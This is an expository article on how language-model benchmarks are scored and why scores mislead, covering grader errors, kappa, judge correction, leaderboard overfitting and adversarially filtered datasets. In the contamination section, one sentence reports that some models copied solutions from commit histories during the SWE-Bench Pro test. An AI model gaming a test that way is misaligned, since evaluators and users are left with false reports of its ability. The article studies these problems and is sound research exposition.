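# Adversarial benchmark design and criteria drift in the evaluation of language models

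## How benchmarks score language models, and how scores mislead

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks with a procedure for turning a model's answers into a score. Each question or task, with the material needed to grade it, is called an item. Some benchmarks have a few dozen items and some have hundreds of thousands. The score is usually the share of items the model got right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a benchmark as a shared framework that a research community picks for comparing models.

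Scores now have considerable influence outside research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its current flagship model, opens with benchmark results, and according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company uses such measurements when it makes decisions about deployment and safety. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter a great deal when regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. People choosing a model to buy or build on also look at benchmark results.

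Hard benchmarks can become easy within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a newer model under one set-up and 99.9% under another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and no longer differ by more than statistical noise. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but that count depends on how noise is calculated. When they switched to the textbook formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed.

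### One item, from question to leaderboard

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the steps in running it. The evaluator first puts each question in a prompt. One common template tells the model to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of its answer, while another just asks for the letter. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. Public implementations variously default to 0, 0.5 and 1. Software called the harness presents the question, runs any actions the model takes and collects the answer.

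A grader then turns the answer into a score. For GPQA-Diamond, it normally uses a text pattern to find the letter in the reply, then compares that letter with the answer key. A match earns one point. The leaderboard shows the average over all items, and often over several runs.

Even in this simple case, Epoch AI got averages between 74% and 80% for one model by trying different prompts and temperatures. With 198 items, a spread like that means little, because at a true score of 77% the standard error of a single run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16%.

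The harness affects scores far more when the model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold (the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Mundane settings also affect scores. Engineers at Anthropic found that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

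The two ARC-AGI-3 figures for GPT-6 Astra also come from two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread in the press was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had printed this comparison itself. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead is still very large when both models use the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much the same two features alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

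### Four kinds of grader

Most benchmarks use string matching, which compares the answer with a stored one. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the papers they reviewed, at least for part of the scoring. String matching fails when a correct answer is written in an unexpected form. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the stored answer was 448/15625 and the grader rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, although the two are equal. Hand-written rules for recognizing equivalent forms solve only part of the problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular sets of such rules for mathematics and found that on average they rejected about 14% of correct answers. The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solve harder items with more complicated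 answers, so this kind of grading tends to underrate the best models most.

Benchmarks usually grade computer code by running tests, which miss errors in behaviour they don't exercise. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change with which human developers fixed the bug, so the tests were written to check that particular repair and not every other repair a model might invent. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, all from leading systems, and rejected 2,184 of them. Such errors can change the order of a leaderboard. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrongly passed patches on the same benchmark, and adding its tests and repairing the program that reads test results changed the ranks of 11 out of 45 systems.

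People can grade things that no string or test captures, such as whether a summary is fair. They usually work from a rubric, the written criteria that a grader has to apply, but they still disagree. For their own review, Bean and colleagues had 46 papers coded twice by experts, and agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders were classifying papers rather than marking answers, but they were specialists with a detailed codebook.

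A judge is a language model used as a grader. Judges are cheap, can follow a rubric, and can recognize "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same answer, but they also accept many wrong answers. On 500 mathematics items, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* counted 168 wrong answers that a judge accepted, while a rule-based grader accepted none. Epoch AI notes that the choice of judge can also shift a benchmark's scores noticeably.

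Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found a general tendency for string and rule graders to err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and for tests and judges to err mostly by accepting wrong ones. But one model-based grader in their survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type.

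### Counting a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items, and 400 of its answers are really good. An invented grader then sorts them like this:

| | Really good | Really bad | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader accepts | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Grader rejects | 40 | 510 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The grader accepts 90 of the 600 bad answers, a false pass rate of 15%. It rejects 40 of the 400 good answers, a false fail rate of 10%. Of the 450 answers it accepts, 360 are good, a precision of 80%. The leaderboard would show 45% for a model whose true score is 40%.

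The same two error rates affect other models' scores differently. A weak model with 100 good answers gets 90 of them accepted along with 135 bad ones, so it scores 22.5% instead of the correct 10%, and precision falls to 40%. A strong model with 900 good answers scores 82.5% instead of 90%. The grader therefore overstates the weak model's score, understates the strong one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 60. Formulas can undo the shrinkage when both error rates are known. Precision measured on one model's answers doesn't carry over to another's, even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

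Published figures often leave the denominator unclear. *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests. If its stronger tests are right, the original tests had a precision of about 80% on those systems. Calculating their false pass rate, the share of wrong patches that passed, would also require a count of the wrong patches they rejected. For the judge that accepted 168 wrong answers, Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives, their term for false passes, but that is a share of all 500 answers. The judge also rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 of the 500 were wrong, and its false pass rate was at least 168/419, or about 40%.

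### Why raw agreement misleads

People often test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a person or a second judge and reporting how often they agree. This rate can be high even when both judges ignore the answers. If two such judges each pass 90% of answers at random, both pass the same answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time.

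Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random judges, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, but its kappa is also 0 and its false pass rate is 100%.

In a typical use of kappa, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label thousands of answers, checked 1,000 of the labels against human judgments, and got 0.93, which is very high. But kappa combines false passes and false fails into one number, and it can be high when two judges make the same mistakes. It is best read alongside the error rates.

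### When the grading is right and the score still misleads

A perfect grader only establishes that the answers were correct, which may not show that a model has the ability people care about. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it's supposed to measure. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. A model can fail a problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful as the claim gets closer to "logical reasoning". It seems right to judge validity separately for each claim, since the same score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one.

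Contamination, a model's exposure to benchmark items or answers before or during the test, weakens even the narrow claim. Models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singh (2024), in *The Vulnerability of Language Model Benchmarks*, measured contamination as the share of test items that also appear in the training data, but noted that closely related text can also inflate scores. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI gave growing contamination as a reason for dropping that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the SWE-Bench Pro test.

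### Words with several meanings

Writers on benchmarks use "adversarial" in at least three senses. The first describes items that designers write or keep because models fail them. In adversarial filtering, a designer runs a chosen model over a pool of candidate items and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. The second sense describes a benchmark built to resist gaming, in which people or models raise the score by means that don't show the ability being tested. *SWE-ABS* uses the word in roughly this sense for its strengthened tests. The third describes inputs made to test the judge, such as the blank characters and garbled text that Huang and colleagues fed to theirs. A benchmark can be adversarial in one sense and not the others. For example, a benchmark full of items that models fail is still easy to game if its answers are online, and it may rely on a judge that accepts gibberish.

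"Drift" needs the same care, because a standard can move in different ways:

- Criteria drift is a change in what graders count as good, caused by seeing more of the outputs they grade. Someone might start marking summaries with no view on length and be failing the long ones by the fortieth. The name comes from a user study.
- Benchmark revision is a change to the items, reference answers, grader or harness between versions of a benchmark. The corrections in *UTBoost* are an example: ranks moved although no model had changed.
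- Judge drift is a change in a judge's verdicts on the same answers after its model or prompt changes. A company that updates the model behind a judge can cause it without the benchmark's owner touching anything.

Evaluators can detect benchmark revisions by keeping a careful version history, and judge drift by regularly rescoring an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. Criteria drift is harder to detect because the people who assigned those labels may have been changing their criteria.

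A "negative-result dataset" here means a published set of answers known to be bad, or of cases that judges got wrong, for use in testing judges. The term isn't settled, and many scientists would take it to mean a collection of experiments that found no effect. Similar collections exist for other graders under other names. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) offers 54,830 incorrect patches and 27,749 correct ones for 619 programming tasks, so researchers can measure both the false pass rate and the false fail rate of a new set of program tests. However, the labels come from rerunning each task's official tests, and 342 of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks broken. Any faulty task that survived the selection would cause patches to be mislabeled.

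## What theory says about optimised tests and imperfect judges

Benchmark scores tend to become less trustworthy once people work to raise them. This is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and argues that benchmark gaming and several failures in AI safety training follow this pattern, though it doesn't claim a single cause. The law gives no quantities, but theorists have derived some for simple cases, such as a test that people take repeatedly or a judge whose error rates are known. These results are exact, but real benchmarks only partly meet their assumptions.

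### Trying again on the same test

Suppose an organiser keeps n labelled items hidden and scores k models on them. If the developers chose all k models before seeing any scores, a standard bound applies:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Here k has little effect, because the exponential term shrinks so fast. With 4,000 items, the organiser can be 95% sure that ten scores are all within 2.7 points of the truth, and equally sure that a thousand are all within 3.6.

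The bound fails when developers use earlier scores to choose each new model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes/no answers that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each item. Each remaining set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. The error then grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance.

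By a rough calculation for 4,000 hidden items, the best of 400 random sets would score about 52.3%, and the majority vote about 57%. With 1,600 sets, the best would score 52.7% and the vote about 64%. The attacker's accuracy on new items is 50% in both cases.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when nobody is cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on pure noise. She had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records (the ones set aside for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. She kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score was inflated because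 she had used the same holdout to pick the attributes and to test the classifier.

### Rationing the feedback

Both groups propose to protect the hidden items by revealing less about them. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, a program called Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the program. She submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
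2. The program calculates it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training figure. She learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she has overfitted. The program returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
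5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record. If the answers barely depend on any one holdout item, she can't use them to fit her model to the holdout. The number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times she can overfit grows at most quadratically, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. On the random data, Thresholdout removed the false 63%, though Dwork and colleagues ran it with smaller parameters than their proof requires.

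Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and was designed for competitions:

1. The organiser stores each team's best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it on the hidden items.
3. If it beats the stored score by more than a fixed margin, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise the team just sees its old best score again.

If a new best score must beat the old one by at least 0.01, the best score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes. The possible histories of feedback are then few enough that the bound for fixed models can cover all of them at once. With k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. In exchange, the organiser tracks only the best score instead of reporting an accurate score for every submission. Some such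 concession is unavoidable because, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

Blum and Hardt also built a version without a preset margin, in which an improvement has to exceed its own standard error. They used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real contest on the competition platform Kaggle and got almost the same ranking. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it protects a leaderboard against overfitting. The evidence for protection comes from their simulated attack, in which Kaggle's usual scoring quickly drifted away from the true scores while the Ladder's error stayed small.

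It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Both guarantees require the organiser to control all access to the hidden items, but many language benchmarks publish their questions and answers, so developers can test privately as often as they like. The Ladder, if run separately for each team, also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that privately tests many variants of a model and submits the best is in a similar position to a participant with many accounts. The Ladder's error bound is also too wide to be useful on a small test. For 100 submissions to a test with 198 items, like GPQA-Diamond, the bound is about 37 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

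Both methods also assume that the items are independent draws from some population. They protect only the estimate of a model's score on that population and do not address construct validity.

These are worst-case results, however. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because developers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. So it seems wrong to assume that an old benchmark must be badly overfitted just because thousands of people have used it. Measuring the actual overfitting requires fresh test items.

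### Adding the items that models fail

Another response to a worn-out test is to keep adding items that current models get wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed this as a repeated process. Let D stand for the full range of cases people care about. In each round:

1. Developers train a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of the current benchmark.
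2. Annotators find the cases in D that this classifier gets wrong and sample evenly from them.
3. The organiser mixes these failures, in equal parts, with the starting data and the failures from every earlier round. The mixture is the next benchmark.

At the end, all the classifiers vote. If developers could fit each benchmark perfectly, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right.

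Real developers leave some error. Suppose ε = 1% and the starting data represent D well. The first classifier fails on 1% of D. Those failures make up half of the second benchmark, and the second classifier errs on at most 1% of that whole benchmark, so it errs on at most 2% of the first classifier's failures. The two classifiers therefore share mistakes on at most 0.02% of D. If we count the other two pairs' shared mistakes in the same way, a majority vote of the three classifiers is wrong on at most 0.11% of D. In general, three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

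Further rounds may bring no improvement, because each old batch becomes a smaller share of the mixture as batches accumulate. A classifier can then keep its total error under ε and still get many old cases wrong again. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting, the vote's error can remain at least ε²/8.

A proof like this shows only that bad cases exist. To see whether they are common, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They first removed every item that a base model misclassified, so zero error was possible, but the vote's error still levelled off above zero. Runs that started badly also stayed bad. A nested design, in which three runs of three rounds build on one another's failures, reduces the error to order ε³ but requires nine rounds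 of annotation.

Label noise does more damage. Suppose 5% of the cases in D carry random yes/no labels. Any classifier gets half of these wrong, which is 2.5% of D, and a good one gets at most another 1% of D wrong elsewhere. At least 71% of the failures that annotators collect (2.5 of every 3.5) then have meaningless labels. If developers cut the classifier's other errors to 0.5% of D, the share rises to 83%. Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy cases can fill a substantial part of the benchmark for many rounds when they outnumber a classifier's avoidable errors. Classifiers trained on that benchmark can then do unexpectedly badly on all other cases.

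The model assumes annotators who can find every failure, which makes the negative results stronger, since real annotators do worse. It also measures a benchmark's quality by the classifiers that people train on it. Developers of today's language models aren't supposed to train on benchmark items, so the stall at ε² has little to do with whether a renewed test ranks those models correctly. Few projects have run long enough to reach a stall. The longest that Shirali and colleagues knew of, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), had 20 rounds. The result on label noise seems more relevant. It assumes little more than that items enter the benchmark because a model failed them, so it should also apply to adversarial filtering, even in the first round.

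### Correcting for a judge's errors

Now leave the items alone and consider the judge. Let t be a model's true success rate. The judge accepts most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so

observed pass rate = (1 − false fail rate) × t + false pass rate × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t and solving gives

t = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false fail rate − false pass rate)

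Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers.

If a judge has the same error rates for every model and J is positive, the observed rate rises whenever t rises. Scores are then distorted but the ranking is right, apart from sampling noise. With unequal error rates the ranking can flip. Take two models and a judge that is more easily fooled by the weaker one:

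| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| False fail rate | 5% | 5% |
| False pass rate | 10% | 25% |
| Observed pass rate | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 45% |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both | 50% | 54.7% |

Model A's observed rate is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.525, and B's is 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.565. The last row shows the result of measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct both scores, which is tempting because human labels are expensive. B's lead grows from 4 points to 4.7, though B is the worse model. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J, so when J is positive it can widen the gap but not reverse it.

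Fiedler (2026) studied this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction estimated the difference between the models less accurately than the raw scores did. On real answers to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a shared correction ranked the better model lower with high confidence. In mathematics, the same judge's values were 0.40 and 0.52, a small enough difference to be due to chance.

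Even with the right error rates, a correction is imprecise when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies sampling error. A 2-point error in the observed rate becomes 2.4 points at J = 0.85 and 10 points at J = 0.2. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting any correction, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

A judge's error rate can also vary within one model's answers. The judge may be reliable on short factual replies and poor on long arguments, so its average error rate changes with the mix of items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can estimate error rates separately for different regions of the outputs.

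### Why a weak judge can prefer weaker models

There is a systematic reason to expect unequal error rates. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a judge that grades replies to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own answers. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, and every model it grades is right on all of those and some others.

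Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and two models also get those questions right. A model with 85% true accuracy agrees with the judge on that 80% and on the 15% where both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so it scores 95%. A model with 95% true accuracy agrees with the judge on the same 80% and on the 5% where both are wrong, so it scores 85%. The judge ranks the less accurate model higher because it marks models down for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

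Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, and most questions have more than one wrong answer. In a more realistic test with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3 70B supply the answer key for the ten leading models on the exam benchmark MMLU. Although the judge's own accuracy was 79%, the ranking was heavily scrambled, but not fully reversed.

Even agreement well above chance doesn't rule out such reversals. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of a model's answers, its score for that model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. It could overrate one model by that much and underrate another by the same amount, so without further assumptions, a ranking is only guaranteed to be correct for models more than 2(1 − r) apart. At 85% agreement, which counts as good, the models must be more than 30 points apart. To separate models 2 points apart, a judge would need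 more than 99% agreement on each. This is again a worst case, since it requires nearly all the judge's errors to favour the same model.

### Many tries at one item

A low false pass rate can still be a problem if a model gets many attempts and only one has to pass. For k independent bad answers,

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − false pass rate)^k

With a false pass rate of 1% and 100 answers, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 300 answers it is 95%.

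A judge's passes are least reliable on hard items. Suppose a model answers an item correctly once in 1,000 tries, and the judge has a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 1%. Precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, is then 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. So if someone samples until an answer passes, that answer is probably wrong, even though the judge grades about 99% of answers correctly.

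The assumption that tries are independent is doubtful. If the 1% comes from a few broken items whose tests accept anything, then 100 tries on a sound item produce no false passes, and the share of items wrongly passed stays at 1%. Conversely, a model that can see which attempts pass may learn what the judge tends to overlook, and so get more false passes than random sampling would. A false pass rate measured on single answers therefore doesn't determine the rate under repeated sampling, so it makes sense to measure it again with the number of tries the benchmark allows.

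### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators can correct for unequal error rates by having people grade some of each model's answers. The judge grades many answers, people grade n of them, and the evaluator adds the average human-minus-judge difference on those n to the judge's average. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives an estimate that is right on average however biased the judge is, provided the n answers are a random sample and the human grades are correct.

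A judge is then useful only for reducing the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that the largest possible reduction depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting, n labels are as useful as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would be without a judge. If a model is right 40% of the time, and the judge fails 10% of its good answers and passes 15% of its bad ones, ρ² is about 0.55 and each label is as useful as about 2.2 labels without the judge.

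Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies or how the evaluator combines them. The reduction can be far smaller. For the yes/no judge above and the model with 85% accuracy, ρ is about −0.1, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by less than 1%.

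The theorem holds for pass/fail scores, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge scores on a scale. It compares how often the judge grades correctly with how often the model answers correctly, so the limit may not apply to a judge that has a reference answer, even if the judge couldn't have solved the item. Without such help, the limit applies to the newest models, which are often better than any available judge. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when a leading model of the time graded much weaker ones.

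## Experiments in building items that models fail

Since about 2018, researchers have tried to keep benchmarks hard by building them from items that existing models get wrong. Some select the items with a program, and others pay people to write questions while a model answers live. Scores on the resulting benchmarks dropped, often by tens of points. The drop is hard to interpret, because a model can have the ability being tested and still fail an item that exploits a quirk specific to that model or has a wrong answer key.

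### Filtering the wrong answers

SWAG is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. A model reads one caption and the opening words of the next, then picks one of four endings. When people write the wrong endings for such questions, they leave traces in length and word choice, and a model can use these to find the right answer without understanding the scene. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a language model write the wrong endings instead and introduced adversarial filtering to choose among them:

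1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each context. The program assigns a few of them to the context and keeps the others in reserve.
2. The program splits the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, it looks for easy wrong endings, which the classifier scores below the real one. It swaps two of these per context for reserve endings that the classifier scores higher.
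4. It returns to step 2 with a new split, and stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.
5. People check the result. Each worker sees the real ending among five generated ones, marks each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picks the best two.

This version keeps the question and changes its wrong options, while some later versions drop whole items. The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, because the aim was to remove stylistic clues. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the models of the time scored below 60%.

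Then BERT, a much stronger language model, reached over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% without the context, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled, so it had mostly learned to recognise the generator's style. When the filtering was repeated with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75% on the old generator's endings, but it fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model. The old generator's endings all seem to have carried the same traces, so the filter had no better candidates to choose from.

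The new benchmark, HellaSwag, had 70,000 items drawn from video captions and how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, where chance was 25%. An older model that was not used in the filtering scored 59% on SWAG but only 33.3% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that a set made adversarial for BERT was also adversarial for every other model.

HellaSwag has since developed the same weakness as SWAG. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, showed models the four endings without the question. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending about 70% of the time, compared with 92% with the question. Across models, about 68% of predictions stayed the same when the question was missing or replaced by filler text. Gemini 2.5 Flash also labeled all 10,042 items in the public validation set, and marked 85.1% of them as having utterly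 implausible wrong endings. On a sample, its labels agreed with people's about as well as people's labels agreed with each other.

Some of this implausibility is deliberate. HellaSwag aimed for endings that people would find ridiculous but BERT would not. This works only while models can't recognise a nonsensical ending by itself. Once they can, they can answer many of the items without relating the ending to the scene.

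### Filtering whole items

AFLite, first used in *WinoGrande* (2019), is a cheaper method that works on an existing dataset and needs no generated endings:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random sample of the items, then discard that sample. For *WinoGrande*, this took 6,000 of 53,000 problems.
2. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
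4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove a batch of the most predictable items and return to step 3. Stop when too few items score above a preset threshold, or when the set has shrunk to a target size.

The method is fast because the language model processes each item only once. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering also cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but randomly cutting the data to the same size lowered accuracy only to 88.3%. A filter built on a much weaker model still lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 78.9%.

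There is good evidence that AFLite removes real shortcuts. Before filtering, a version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 72.0%, which should be impossible if the answer depends on both sentences. After filtering, it scored 48.5%, still well above the one in three expected from guessing, so some clues survived. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the method may also discard items that are easy for legitimate reasons. The algorithm cannot distinguish these from items with a giveaway word.

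### Writing against a live model

People can look for weaknesses that no program would find. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same task as SNLI but had paid workers write the second sentence while a model tried to classify the pair. The worker got a passage and a target label, wrote a sentence to match, and saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model got the label right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

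When the model failed, two other people checked the label. If they disagreed, a third decided, and the researchers discarded items that remained in dispute. The test sets contain only failures that passed this check, some of them written by workers whose sentences never appear in the training data. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and repeated the process.

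| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa group | Stronger RoBERTa group |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent model failures | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Failures confirmed by others | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

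Failures rose slightly in round 3 because it used a wider range of passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed failures fell to 6.9%. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI after the same training, so the new items were far harder for it.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website, which launched with four tasks: sentence-pair inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. In the sentiment task, workers who edited a real product review to fool the model produced more varied language than workers who started from a blank page. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, because the labels depend so much on context. The team also expected the work to become harder as models improved, and thought that linguists who know where models tend to fail would become essential.

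### What low scores on these items mean

A benchmark built from one model's failures is especially hard for that model. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, BERT scored 0% by design. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%, although the two were only about one point apart on SNLI. In the second round the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, and the order reversed. A RoBERTa with the same training as the target models scored 19.3%, while a BERT with similar training scored 32.6%, about the 33% expected from random guessing. BERT didn't need any skill to score higher, because selecting items that fooled RoBERTa had pushed RoBERTa's score below chance.

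Nie and colleagues interpreted RoBERTa's low score differently. At each turn, the writers had tried to fool a model chosen at random from a group, so a score below chance suggests that they had found weaknesses common to the whole class of models. Both interpretations seem right, but under either one the set is not a fair way to compare BERT with RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the problem more widely in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered test sets with AFLite using 18 different models and found that stronger filter models lowered all models' scores more. On Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering set, they again found lower scores for most models and a disproportionate drop for the model that the writers had tried to fool.

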